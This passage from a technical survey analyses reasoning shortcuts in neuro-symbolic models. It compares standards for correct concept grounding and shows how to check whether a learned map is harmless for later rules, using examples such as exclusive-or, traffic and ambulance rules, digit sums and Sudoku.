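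The definition's implications are less clear when the rules are fixed. Bortolotti and colleagues state in a proof that only the intended grounding then has the intended semantics, which makes their count of shortcuts agree with that of Marconato and colleagues. But the definition itself accepts other groundings. Flipping both bits, exchanging them, or doing both satisfies both equations with the exclusive-or rule unchanged. On the two-bit task, the counting formula therefore gives 15 shortcuts, while the definition gives 12. The formula suits an engineer who will feed the concepts into other systems under their given names, while the definition suits one who will match the names first. A paper that reports "no shortcuts" should say which it used.

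### Match up to symmetry

Fixed rules can determine a one-to-one grounding at most up to symmetry. If the data cover every combination, a grounding is equivalent to the intended one exactly when it is one-to-one and keeps every label correct. The next table shows how many groundings meet each standard on three tasks, using an extractor that can learn any map.

| Rule | Keep every label | Match up to symmetry | Match up to reordering and renaming | Exact match |
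|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop for a red light or a pedestrian | 27 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 65,536 | 576 | 24 | 1 |

The renaming column uses the literal definition from Bortolotti and colleagues, with the rules fixed. On the two-bit task, the renaming and symmetry standards accept the same models, so they are easy to confuse. On the stopping rule, only the intended model and the one that swaps pedestrians with red lights pass the renaming standard. The symmetry standard also accepts a model that reports "both" when there is only a red light and "red light only" when there are both. That model still gives every scene on the road its own code, but a person would need a table of whole scenes to read the codes.

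Researchers also differ over which relabellings count as symmetries. Takemura and colleagues use a single relabelling of values for all the outputs at once. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, shows that this does not fit benchmarks whose concepts have different kinds of values. One such benchmark, CLE4EVR, contains images of two objects, each with a colour, shape, material and size that can take two or three values. When Xu padded the lists of values to a common length so that one relabelling could cover them all, symmetries failed to connect 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and the result depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the attributes. When each attribute had its own relabelling, symmetries connected every pair.

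Xu's symmetries can rename the values of each concept separately but cannot exchange two concepts. For concepts that are either true or false, Xu proves that these symmetries connect all the solutions exactly when the solutions form an *affine coset*, meaning that the bitwise exclusive-or of any three solutions is also a solution. The combinations 01 and 10, which share a label in the two-bit task, form an affine coset. The three "stop" combinations 01, 10 and 11 do not, because their exclusive-or is 00, which means "go". So in Xu's analysis no symmetry connects a lone pedestrian with a lone red light, although exchanging the two concepts is the standard example of a harmless-looking mistake. Any claim that a model is correct "up to symmetry" has to specify which relabellings it allows.

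Xu also tested how well symmetries describe the errors of trained models, using digit arithmetic with ten training runs per task. In 94 cases the models got the concepts wrong but the label right, always when the product of two digits was zero. A symmetry connected the prediction to the truth in about 70% of these cases. For example, a symmetry connects (0, 3) to (0, 7), but not to (3, 0). Finding these errors only at zero products proves little, because Xu's simulation of independent misreadings gave the same result. But the trained models made about 50% more of these errors than the simulation did, 9.4 per run against 6.2.

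Takemura and colleagues and Xu both still call a symmetric alternative a shortcut. Xu treats two shortcuts that differ by a symmetry as the same failure, which leaves an analyst fewer cases to examine but does not make any of them acceptable. The AND test supports this caution. Flipping both bits is a symmetry of exclusive-or but gives the wrong answer for half of the combinations under AND, so a symmetry of the training rule need not be a symmetry of the next rule.

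*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses symmetry differently. When the labels don't distinguish between several combinations, the desired extractor spreads its confidence evenly over them. If the exclusive-or of two bits is 1, it gives 01 and 10 a probability of one half each, and the label still has a probability of one. An extractor that treats the bits as independent cannot do this. If it gives each bit a probability of one half, all four combinations get one quarter, and the label's probability falls to one half. To be certain of the label, it has to put all its probability on 01 or on 10, although nothing in the data favours either.

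### Match on stated uses

The uses on the list may be rules, explanations that a person will read, or properties that a formal check will test. Each is a function u of the concept values. A grounding passes if

u(α(g)) = u(g), for every use u on the list and every scene g in which someone will apply it.

How strict this standard is depends on the list. If the only use is the exclusive-or, all 16 groundings pass. Adding AND leaves four. Adding a display that shows the value of the first bit leaves only the intended grounding, because the exclusive-or and the first bit together determine the second. Exact match is therefore the special case in which someone will use every concept under its own name.

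None of these authors adopts this as a definition, but Bortolotti and colleagues come close when they say that several concept vocabularies, at different levels of abstraction, may be valid for one task. The four groundings that are safe for AND all preserve the number of ones, so all four would become exact matches if an engineer replaced the two bits with a single concept, "number of ones", with the values 0, 1 and 2. The merged model in the traffic example would likewise be correct if its only concept were "something to stop for". Bortolotti and colleagues add that if a vocabulary is too coarse, its concepts no longer determine the label.

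Listing the uses lets the standard measure harm directly. It accepts a collapse that affects no listed use and rejects a flip that looks harmless but would break a listed rule. But it protects only the listed uses, and engineers often reuse concepts in ways they did not foresee. Suppose an engineer approves a grounding that merges 01 with 10 because it is safe for both exclusive-or and AND, and a colleague later needs to know which bit was on. The extractor's output does not contain the answer, so the colleague has to retrain the extractor. If the engineer had instead approved the grounding that flips both bits, AND would have failed at once, but the colleague could have repaired it by inverting the two outputs.

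## Checking a grounding against the rules that will be used later

An engineer can apply the standard of matching on stated uses to one use at a time. A concept map α is *harmless* for a use u if u gives the same result on the predicted concepts as on the true ones:

u(α(g)) = u(g), for every combination g that will occur when someone applies u.

A map can be wrong about every scene and still pass the check. If u also takes an input that the extractor does not produce, such as a dispatcher's emergency signal, the two sides must agree for every value of that input.

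Every map that survives training is harmless for the training rule. For any other rule u, whether the learned map is harmless depends on which one it is, and engineers seldom know that because they trained the extractor without annotated concepts. But they can often check whether every surviving map would be harmless for u. If so, using the extractor with u is *safe*, and they need no further evidence about the concepts before relying on it.

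The cases below assume that the training data contain every combination that will occur later. A map fitted only to the training combinations can fail on others even under the old rule, which is a separate problem.

### Rules that depend only on the training label

If the extractor can learn any map, a later rule is safe exactly when its result depends only on the training label.

- Suppose u depends only on the label, so that u(c) = h(β(c)) for some function h. Then u(α(g)) = h(β(α(g))) = h(β(g)) = u(g) for every map α that keeps the labels right.
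- Suppose it does not. Then some pair of combinations, c and c′, have the same label but different results under u. The map that exchanges c and c′ and leaves everything else alone keeps every label right, but it gives the wrong result for u when the true combination is c.

The proof is derived here, but its second step resembles the argument by which Marconato and colleagues show that an extractor is not identifiable.

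The exchange in the second step is one-to-one, so preventing collapse, for example with a reconstruction penalty, does not make any more rules about a single scene safe. It keeps information that someone may later use to repair the concepts, but until someone does, the unsafe rules remain unsafe.

There are 16 yes-or-no rules about two true-or-false concepts. After training on the stopping rule, four of them are safe: always "yes", always "no", "there is a red light or a pedestrian", and its opposite. The other twelve, including "there is a pedestrian", fail under some map that fits the training data perfectly.

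At the other extreme, Marconato and colleagues describe a task that labels two bits with 2C₁ + C₂. Each of the four combinations gets its own label, from 0 to 3, so all 16 rules about the two bits depend only on the label and are therefore safe.

The result also implies that an engineer who keeps the extractor's design can make an unsafe rule safe only by adding training labels that, together with the old ones, determine the new rule's output. The simplest choice is to label some examples with that output.

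### An ambulance that may cross red lights

Marconato and colleagues introduced the ambulance in their 2023 paper as a warning about reusing concepts learned under the stopping rule. The new rule in the overview is that if there is an emergency and no pedestrian, the vehicle may go. Taken literally, this implication does not determine what happens when there is a pedestrian. The table follows what the rule evidently means, that in an emergency the ambulance goes unless there is a pedestrian. The table also assumes that the emergency signal is always correct.

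| What is on the road | Correct action | Concepts exchanged | Merged into "red light" | Merged into "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | stop (wrong) | go | stop (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go (wrong) | go (wrong) | stop |
| Both | stop | stop | go (wrong) | stop |

The exchanged model is wrong in two of the four cases. At a red light with nobody crossing, the ambulance waits when it should go. When a pedestrian is crossing and the light is not red, it drives on when it should stop. Marconato and colleagues describe the failure as going when there are pedestrians on the road, but this happens only when the light is not red. If the light is red, the extractor detects both concepts and the ambulance stops.

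The model that merges everything into "red light" also makes two errors, both dangerous. The model that merges everything into "pedestrian" makes only one error, always waiting at red lights. It can't distinguish the two concepts and is useless as an ambulance controller, but it never drives at a pedestrian. Counting wrong concepts would rate the two models equally, because each misreports two of the four scenes. Marconato and colleagues point out that existing remedies implicitly treat all unintended groundings as equally serious, and they leave methods that weigh the harm of each as an open problem.

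The engineer can make the emergency rule safe by also labelling the same images with the correct action in an emergency and training on both labels. A scene with only a red light now has a pair of labels that no other scene shares, "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so the extractor must report it correctly. "Pedestrian only" and "both" still share the same labels, so the extractor may report either scene as "pedestrian only" or "both". Four of the original 27 maps remain, and all four are harmless for both rules, though three are still unintended. An engineer who wanted exact concepts would have to constrain the extractor further, but one who only needed correct actions under these two rules could stop there.

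### Two digits in the wrong order

When one network reads both digits of an addition together, it can swap their order, because the sum stays the same. The table shows what happens to several later rules when the digits are 4 and 5. It also includes (3, 6), another reading that gives the correct sum.

| Later rule | Correct reading (4, 5) | Exchanged (5, 4) | Read as (3, 6) | Digit pairs that the exchange gets wrong |
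|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | none |
| Product | 20 | 20 | 18 | none |
| Larger digit | 5 | 5 | 6 | none |
| First minus second | −1 | 1 | −3 | 90 of 100 |
| Two-digit number | 45 | 54 | 36 | 90 of 100 |

The product and the larger digit stay correct when the two digits are swapped because neither depends on order. Subtraction and reading the digits as a number do depend on order, so they are right only when the digits are equal. Reading 91 as 19 gives an error of 72, and in general a two-digit number read in reverse is off by nine times the difference between its digits.

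The exchange leaves the product unchanged, but the column for (3, 6) shows that the product is still not safe. A network that can learn any map can send (4, 5) to (3, 6) and leave other pairs unchanged. Every sum stays right, but the product for (4, 5) becomes 18 instead of 20. Only rules that depend on the sum alone are safe, such as whether it is above 9 or what its last digit is. To rely on the product, an engineer needs evidence other than correct sums that the network has learned either the intended map or the exchange.

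A separate reader for each digit removes the exchange, but small training sets can still leave other errors. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. A reader that takes 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets both sums right. They warn that such concepts would fail at multiplication. On the same two training pairs, the reader gets the product of 0 and 1 right but gives 1 instead of 0 for the product of 0 and 2.

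### Flipped bits

A restricted extractor leaves fewer maps, so the set of safe rules can only grow or stay the same. The exclusive-or of two bits is a case where it stays the same at first. Reading each bit separately removes every unintended map except the one that flips both bits. But the flip alone turns 00 into 11 and 01 into 10, so a safe rule must still give the same result for 00 and 11, and for 01 and 10. These are the rules that depend only on the exclusive-or, the same four as before. (The logical "and" of the two bits is not among them.)

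Restricting the network to reading each bit separately raises the number of safe rules about four bits from 16 to 256, out of 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules. If a network reads the bits in pairs and can learn any map, a rule is safe only if it depends solely on the exclusive-or of each pair. If the network reads each bit separately, a rule is safe whenever flipping all four bits leaves its result unchanged. For example, the rule "the first bit equals the third" is safe with the restriction but not without it.

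Whether a rule survives the flip does not depend simply on how much it resembles the training rule, as the following table shows.

| Later rule | Effect of flipping every bit | Combinations that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of four bits | unchanged | none of 16 |
| Parity of three bits | reversed | all 8 |
| Majority of three bits | reversed | all 8 |
| All three bits are equal | unchanged | none of 8 |
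| At least one of three bits is 1 | wrong at the extremes | 2 of 8 (000 and 111) |

Parity records whether the number of ones is odd, and for two bits it is the same as the exclusive-or. Flipping one bit changes the parity, so flipping four bits leaves it unchanged and flipping three reverses it. A flipped reader, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, would therefore score 100% on the parity of four bits and 0% on the parity of three, although both rules extend the exclusive-or it learned from. Testing it on four bits alone would not reveal the error.

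The rule that is wrong for only two combinations is in some ways the worst of them. With a single labelled example, an engineer would notice a model that is always wrong and could correct it by reversing its answers. A model that fails only when all three bits match could pass many tests before anyone noticed, especially if such cases are rare.

### Writing the new rule in the old vocabulary

Mathematical logic has a general version of this pattern. A *structure* is a set of things with some relations between them, and an *automorphism* is a one-to-one relabelling of those things that preserves every relation. A standard theorem states that, in a finite structure with finitely many relations, the relations definable in first-order logic are exactly those that all automorphisms preserve. First-order formulas use the given relations, "equals", "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

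Every automorphism preserves any relation defined by a formula, because the formula mentions only the given relations and equality, and an automorphism changes neither. The converse holds in a finite structure. For any list of elements, one formula can describe every element in the structure, how they are all related, and which element is at each place in the list. Another list of the same length satisfies this formula exactly when some automorphism turns the first list into the second. A relation that every automorphism preserves can therefore be defined by joining finitely many such formulas with "or". The converse can fail in infinite structures. The natural numbers with "less than" have no automorphism except the identity, so every set of numbers is preserved, but there are more sets of numbers than formulas, so no formula defines some of these sets.

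The concept values in a neuro-symbolic model form a structure whose relations record which combinations of values get which label. If one network reads every position and no surviving map merges two values, the surviving maps are the automorphisms of this structure, and a later rule is safe exactly when it can be written using the training rule and equality. With bits and exclusive-or, "all three bits are equal" can be written this way, but "the first bit is 1" cannot, because nothing in the vocabulary distinguishes 1 from 0.

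The condition about merging is necessary. If a map can send two values to one, even "equals" becomes unsafe in the later rule, because it may come out true for two different things.

### Sudoku with the digits renamed

In Sudoku, many unintended maps can be harmless. Suppose that one network reads every cell of a completed grid and that the label records only whether the grid is valid, meaning that no digit appears twice in any row, column or three-by-three box. These rules depend only on whether two cells hold the same digit.

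The network could map the nine digits to nine values in 9⁹ = 387,420,489 ways. A single valid grid in the training data rules out every map that merges two digits, because each row contains all nine and the merged pair would look like a repeat. An invalid grid rules out nothing more, since equal digits stay equal under any map. That leaves the 9! = 362,880 one-to-one relabellings, including the intended one.

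All of them are harmless for any use that depends only on whether digits are the same or different. A program could use any of these readers to find the cells that conflict, check whether a half-filled puzzle has exactly one solution, or tell a player that the missing cell must match the one in the corner. It could not print the missing digit, because with a reader that uses "7" for 3, it would print 7 instead of 3. Checking validity requires only *discrimination*, or telling things apart, which Marconato and colleagues, following Harnad, distinguish from *identification*, or recognising what each thing is.

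If the network could read the whole grid at once and learn any map, it could send every valid grid to one fixed valid grid. A rule that tests whether two cells match would no longer be safe, and neither would any other rule that depends on more than the grid's validity.

The relabellings become harmful in the variant killer Sudoku, which adds *cages*, groups of cells with a printed total. Exchanging 1 and 2 changes a cage's total only when the cage contains exactly one of them. For a two-cell cage, this happens with 14 of the 36 possible pairs of different digits.

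Every unintended relabelling gets at least one two-cell cage wrong. Let d(a) be the amount by which a relabelling changes the digit a. The total of a cage containing a and b stays right only if d(a) = −d(b). If this held for every pair among three digits a, b and c, then d(a) = −d(b) = d(c) = −d(a), so d(a) would be zero. If the training data had included cages with all 36 pairs, only the intended reader would have fit the data. Larger cages can be less informative. For example, a cage that covers a whole row adds to 45 under any relabelling.

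### Explanations and formal checks as uses

An explanation is also a function of the concepts, but it returns text instead of an action, so the same criterion applies. If the extractor can learn any map, an explanation is safe only when it depends only on the label. "The car stopped because there was a red light or a pedestrian" is safe, but it only restates the rule. "The car stopped because there was a pedestrian" adds information, but it is false under some map that fits the training data. Accurate labels are therefore not enough to justify trust in an explanation that goes beyond the label, which requires annotated concepts, the extractor's design or other evidence about the grounding.

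Some explanations fall between the two. "There were two reasons to stop" stays correct if the extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights, because it still reports both when both are present. An extractor that merges them can't produce this explanation, because it always reports one reason.

In formal verification, a proof about a rule carries over to the road if the map is harmless for that rule. Suppose an analyst proves, under the stopping rule, that the vehicle stops for every combination that includes a pedestrian. This also holds on the road, because every surviving map gives the correct action in every scene. She can prove the same property for the emergency rule, since that rule never allows the ambulance to go when "pedestrian" is on, but the ambulance with exchanged concepts still drives at a pedestrian when there is no red light.

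Marconato and colleagues describe another form of verification, in which an analyst uses the extractor, possibly supplied by a third party, to define the property to check in a different neural network. For example, the analyst might check whether a driving network stops whenever there is a pedestrian, using the extractor's "pedestrian" output to decide which images contain one.

- With the exchanged extractor, she checks whether the network stops at red lights. A network that ignores pedestrians could pass.
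- With the extractor that merges everything into "red light", the "pedestrian" output never comes on. No image counts as a test, so every network passes, including one that never stops.
- With the extractor that merges everything into "pedestrian", she checks whether the network stops for pedestrians and for red lights. This is stricter than she intended, so some good networks may fail, but any network that passes does stop for pedestrians.

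Correct labels do not help here, because the driving network is not the model that produced them.

### Searching for one harmful map

An engineer can check a list of uses in four steps.

1. Write each use as a function of the concepts, including explanations and properties that someone will verify.
2. List the concept combinations in the training data and the combinations that will occur in each use.
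3. Group the combinations by training label. If a use gives the same result throughout every group, it is safe for any extractor. If it does not and the extractor can learn any map, two combinations with the same label and different results are enough to prove it unsafe.
4. If the extractor's design excludes some maps, use a solver to look for a harmful one among those that remain.

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a map α and a combination g such that

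β(α(s)) = β(s) for every s in the support, and u(α(g)) ≠ u(g).

The engineer can write the map α as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value, as Marconato and colleagues explain for a counting program called countrss. If one network reads every digit, the same table applies to each position. If the solver proves that no map the extractor may have learned would cause an error in any scene, the planned use is safe. Otherwise, it returns such a map and a scene in which it would cause an error.

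This question is narrower than asking how many maps fit the training data, and that number can mislead because it includes harmless maps. When a network reads two digits together, M pairs with the same sum can be mapped to one another in M^M ways. Multiplying these numbers over the sums from 0 to 18 gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps, all of them harmless for deciding whether the sum is above 9. A network that reads bits separately has only one unintended map under exclusive-or, but that map always gets the parity of three bits wrong.

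Searching for a harmful mapping can be slow. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has any unintended mapping is coNP-complete. An unintended mapping is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that there are none. Searching for a harmful mapping is at least as hard in the worst case, because an engineer could list "read every concept by name" as a use, which would make every unintended mapping harmful. Counting the mappings is #P-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than deciding whether any exist, but the search doesn't need a count because the solver can stop at the first harmful mapping.

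An example from Takemura and colleagues shows the practical difference. It has four outputs, and the first and last must add to 3, as must the middle two. They suggest adding a constraint that the second output must be 1, and state that this reduces the eight one-to-one mappings to four. It actually leaves two, and four is the correct number if different outputs may share a value.

Suppose the later use is to multiply the middle two outputs. Before the new constraint, their product could be 2 or 0, so the solver would return a harmful mapping. After it, the middle outputs are 1 and 2 in every remaining mapping, so the product is always 2. One unintended mapping still swaps the first and last outputs, so a test for uniqueness would fail. But a search for a mapping that changes the product would find none, and the engineer would not need more labels for this use.

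When the search finds a harmful map, the engineer can annotate the images in the scene it returns. The result of u is wrong in that scene, so the map must report the scene's concepts incorrectly, and the annotation rules the map out. She can repeat this until the search finds no harmful map. Each round fixes the meaning of one more combination, so the number of rounds is at most the number of combinations in use. Takemura and colleagues propose a similar loop that adds constraints until only the intended mapping remains, which can take more rounds than stopping once the listed uses are safe.

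The result depends on an accurate description of the extractor. If the engineer specifies that the network processes each digit separately, but it has access to both, the solver will miss the possibility that the network swaps them. The test also assumes that the trained model gets every training label right. If the solver finds a harmful map, the model could have learned it, but checking whether it did requires examining the trained extractor.

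### When nobody knows the later uses

Engineers often train a concept extractor before anyone has decided everything it will do. Marconato and colleagues report an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In work by Umili and colleagues (2024), an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, and then a door, while avoiding lava. The agent could swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" and still complete the task. Umili and colleagues found very many unintended groundings for the tasks they studied, but these did not harm learning on a single task because they only renamed concepts and never merged them. The swap could do harm when the agent reused its concepts on new tasks. For example, if it had to fetch the gem first and then the pickaxe, it would fetch them in the wrong order.

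Marconato and colleagues recommend that an engineer who cannot annotate every distinction start with those whose loss would do the most harm. This requires only a rough guess about future uses. Training on further tasks can also separate the concepts, but Marconato and colleagues note that nobody yet has an efficient way to design such tasks, partly because judging a candidate task requires the true concepts.

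Another option is to give later users only the information that training has determined. Instead of outputs called "red light" and "pedestrian", the engineer can provide a single output called "reason to stop". An exclusive-or model can provide "the bits differ", and a Sudoku reader can provide a function that compares two cells without naming their digits. Colleagues then cannot write a rule that depends on the missing names. This also prevents them from writing some useful rules, including the ambulance rule, but they discover the problem when they try to write the rule rather than when the ambulance reaches a pedestrian.

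If the engineer releases the named concepts, she can include the training rules, the combinations in the training data, a description of the extractor's design and the list of uses she has checked. Anyone who adds a rule can then run the search for that rule alone. This matters most when the extractor goes to another organisation, such as a company that verifies other people's networks, because it would otherwise have only the names of the outputs to go by.

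## Checking a grounding on inputs not seen in training

The checks so far assume that the training data contain every combination of concepts that will occur later, which is often false. Suppose that no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together. Training then covers only three of the four scenes, and 36 concept maps keep every training label right. The scene with neither object must map to "neither", each scene with one object can map to any of three combinations, and the missing scene can map to any of the four (1 × 3 × 3 × 4). In 27 of these maps, the missing scene still leads to "stop". In the other nine, it maps to "neither", so the car drives on even though the rule is unchanged.

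### Symmetries and coincidences

An unintended grounding can fit the training labels because of the rules or because of the data. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights fits because the exchange is a symmetry of the rules, so it gives the right label in every scene, including those missing from the training data. A map that reads "both" as "neither" fits only because the training data contain no scene with both. Such a map is a *coincidence*, meaning that it gives the right label for every combination in the training data but the wrong label for some other combination.

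To tell them apart, an engineer can test a concept map on every combination instead of only those in the support:

β(α(g)) = β(g), for every combination g, seen or not.

A map that passes gives correct labels on any new combination as long as the rule stays the same. Symmetries pass, and so do some collapses. The model that merges everything into "red light" stops correctly in all four scenes, so its labels are as reliable as those of the model with exchanged concepts, even though its own concepts cannot be repaired. If the rule changes, the map still needs the separate check described earlier.

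The test needs only the rule and the map, not images. An engineer who doesn't know the map can have the solver search for one that fits the support but gives the wrong label on some combination under the training rule. If the solver finds none, the labels will be correct on every combination, even if several groundings remain possible. For example, suppose a network reads two bits separately and the label is their exclusive-or. The network can read the bits correctly, flip them, or call everything 0 or everything 1. Training on the single combination 01, whose label is 1, rules out the two constant readings. The other two give the right label on all four combinations, so training on 01 is enough to ensure correct labels. Even training on all four would not show whether the network reads the bits correctly or flips them.

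In the traffic case, the solver would return a map that sends "both" to "neither". The engineer could rule out all nine dangerous maps by adding images of that scene labeled "stop" as usual, without annotating any concepts. More examples can fix coincidences if they include new combinations, although Marconato and colleagues, when they defined reasoning shortcuts in 2023, described them as the failures that better training or more examples cannot fix.

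### Two sums and sixty readers

With only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the training set allows many unintended readings of the digits. A single network that reads each digit separately can read 4 as any of the ten digits, and the first sum then fixes how it reads 5. It can read 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, and the second sum then fixes how it reads 2. So 10 × 6 = 60 maps of the four digits fit both sums, one of which is the intended map.

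The table compares the intended reader with three of the others, the first of which is the example Marconato and colleagues use.

| How the network reads 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 + 5 (seen) | 3 + 2 (seen) | 2 + 4 | 2 + 5 | 5 + 3 | 5 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (intended) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 4, 1, 3, 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 3, 2, 5, 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

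The reader in the second row gives each of the four digits its own symbol, so it loses no information, but it reads 2 + 4 as 7. A one-to-one map is therefore not always a symmetry. Of the 60 maps, 36 are one-to-one. A reconstruction penalty would remove the other 24, leaving the correct reader and 35 wrong ones.

All 59 unintended maps fit the training data only by coincidence. If the network reads 4 too high by some amount, it must read 5 too low by the same amount, and the same holds for 2 and 3. These errors cancel in the two training sums, 2 + 3 and 4 + 5. Ignoring order, the four digits form eight other pairs, including doubles such as 2 + 2. Thirty-five of the unintended maps get all eight of these sums wrong, and the other 24 get six wrong. Only the intended map gets all ten sums right, because the doubles alone determine every digit.

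A few sums from outside the training set can therefore easily expose a coincidence of this sort. The two sums added earlier, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, together rule out every map except the intended one. Each alone leaves six maps, and no other single sum of these four digits would be enough. This result covers only these four digits. The training set still contains no 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the network could read those six in a million different ways without contradicting any label.

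### Right on everything seen, wrong on something new

All sixty maps are for a network that reads one digit at a time. A network that receives both digits together and can learn any map also has 60 possible readings of the two training pairs, since ten pairs of digits add to 9 and six add to 5. But how it reads those pairs does not constrain how it reads the other 98. It could read (4, 5) and (3, 2) as intended and still read (2, 4) as (9, 9).

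This failure is harder to notice than wrong concepts that happen to give the right labels, because both the labels and the concepts are correct on the training images. The traffic extractor can fail in the same way if it recognises a lone pedestrian and a lone red light perfectly but reports neither when they appear together. For instance, it might have learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the absence of a red light, which never caused an error in training. Annotating every training image or bounding the concept error on the training data would not remove the problem, because both cover only combinations in the support of the training distribution.

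An extractor that reads each object separately avoids the failure under certain conditions. With one reader a for every digit, the concept map has the form

α(g₁, g₂) = (a(g₁), a(g₂)).

If a is right about every digit, α is right about every pair, whether or not the pair occurred in training. The ten doubles from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are enough to determine a, so they also determine α on the other 90 pairs. If a network reads both digits together, the same ten sums don't constrain its output on those 90 pairs.

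The protection has limits:

- **Every value must occur.** A reader that has never seen a 7 may read it as anything.
- **The reader must be right to begin with.** The 59 wrong readers of the two sums also process digits separately.
- **The system must be able to isolate the objects.** On dashcam images this takes bounding boxes, which data sets seldom supply, or an object detector, whose mistakes add noise.
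- **Each object must be simple enough.** If one reader reports both the colour and the shape of an object, it can be right about red spheres and blue cubes and wrong about red cubes, because that combination lies inside a single object.

These conditions also bear on a common argument for neuro-symbolic models, that explicit rules help a system handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis with some encouraging results. For example, Neural Logic Machines generalized from small training instances to larger ones in sorting and graph problems, and a method that trains networks and symbolic components jointly did better than purely neural models at going from shorter to longer additions. According to the paper, whether the benefit carries over depends on whether the encoded knowledge still holds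 in the new setting. The grounding must also carry over. A rule for addition works for any two digits, but the extractor must first read them correctly.

Longer inputs need particular care, because for this purpose a rule applied to more objects is a new rule. The flipped bit reader passes the test for coincidences on the parity of two bits but fails on the parity of three.

### When the model learns its rules as well

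So far, the rules have been correct and fixed during training. Some models learn both the concepts and the rules from labels alone, so the rules can also fit the training data by coincidence. Bortolotti and colleagues call the result a joint reasoning shortcut if no renaming turns the learned concepts and rules into the intended ones.

In the main example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training set contains every pair of digits except those with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit all of it by mapping each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives the correct labels: 0 − 0 = 0 for (even, even), 1 − 1 = 0 for (odd, odd) and 1 − 0 = 1 for (odd, even). An (even, odd) pair gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a possible label.

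The table separates the contribution of the concepts from that of the rule.

| Concepts | Rule | Seen pairs | Unseen (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Is the sum odd? | right | right |
| Parity of each digit | Is the sum odd? | right | right |
| Digits | Is the first odd and the second even? | right | wrong ("even") |
| Parity of each digit | First minus second | right | wrong (−1) |

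The second and fourth models have the same concepts. With the correct rule, these concepts do no harm on the unseen pairs, because the rule depends only on parity. Bortolotti and colleagues still count the second model as a joint shortcut, since its two symbols cannot stand for ten digits. The third model has perfect concepts but still fails. Ranking these models by their concepts alone would put them in the wrong order for this task.

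A model that recognizes every digit correctly can still learn the wrong rule if it must fill in the rule as a table. The table has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and the training data determine 75. Each of the other 25 can be "odd" or "even", so 2²⁵ tables, about 33.6 million, fit the data, and only one is right. Which one the model learns depends on its other tendencies. Bortolotti and colleagues observe that learned rules are often much simpler than the true ones. The subtraction model, with two concept values and one operation, is an example. When they trained a model on this data set without annotations, its label F1 was 0.99 on the seen types of pair and 0.01 on the unseen type.

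Each example also constrains the model less when the rules are learned. In the two-sums task, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 singles out the intended reader because the network has to satisfy ordinary addition. If the model learns its own table of sums, the four examples only require it to use a different entry for each. Of the 10,000 ways to assign ten symbols to the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, 8,010 meet this requirement. Even a model that chose the intended symbols by chance would have no basis for its answer to 2 + 4, because no example uses that entry.

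Raw counts of joint shortcuts can make the danger look greater than it is. In the odd-sum task with only the digits 0 to 3 and all 16 pairs in the training data, 64 concept maps fit under the correct rule if one reader handles both digits but may also swap their order. With a learned table, 110,640 combinations of map and table fit, in line with the roughly 100,000 joint shortcuts that Bortolotti and colleagues report for a small version of the task. Most of these combinations differ only in table entries that the model never uses. For example, a reader that calls every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1" uses four of the 16 entries, so the other 12 can contain anything. If tables that agree on the entries in use are counted as the same, 168 combinations remain, of which 48 have the intended semantics.

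All 110,640 give the right label for all 16 pairs, because the training data covered every pair. An unused entry does no harm unless someone pairs the table with a different extractor. The subtraction model fails because of a gap in its training data. Its rule for (0, 1) also went untrained, but its extractor produces (0, 1) whenever an even digit comes before an odd one.

### Renaming the concepts and the rules together

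Bortolotti and colleagues call concepts anonymous when the model also learns its rules, because nothing then ties a value to a name. Let ψ be any one-to-one renaming of the symbols. Apply it to the output of the extractor, and let the rules undo it before they do anything else:

β(ψ⁻¹(ψ(α(g)))) = β(α(g)), for every combination g.

The renamed model gives the same label as the original on every input, seen or unseen. Ten symbols allow 10! = 3,628,800 such renamings, and no set of labelled examples could distinguish the resulting models. If the rules were fixed, only renamings that are symmetries of the rules would leave every label unchanged.

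The same equation shows that renaming cannot repair a wrong prediction. If we swap the symbols 0 and 1 in the subtraction model and adjust its rule to match, the rule changes from "first minus second" to "second minus first". An (even, odd) pair now becomes (1, 0), and the answer is still 0 − 1 = −1. Renaming also cannot recover the ten digits, because the extractor has merged them into two symbols.

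Renaming is harmless only while the extractor and the rules stay together. In the addition model described earlier, the symbol "0" stood for the digit 4, and the learned table gave 8 for "0" and "0". If an engineer replaces the extractor with an ordinary digit reader but keeps the table, two images of the digit 0 produce the sum 8. If she keeps the extractor but replaces the table with ordinary addition, two images of the digit 4 produce the sum 0. Each half was correct only under the original model's names for the digits. A person who reads "0 + 0 = 8" as an explanation will likewise be misled if they take "0" to mean the digit 0.

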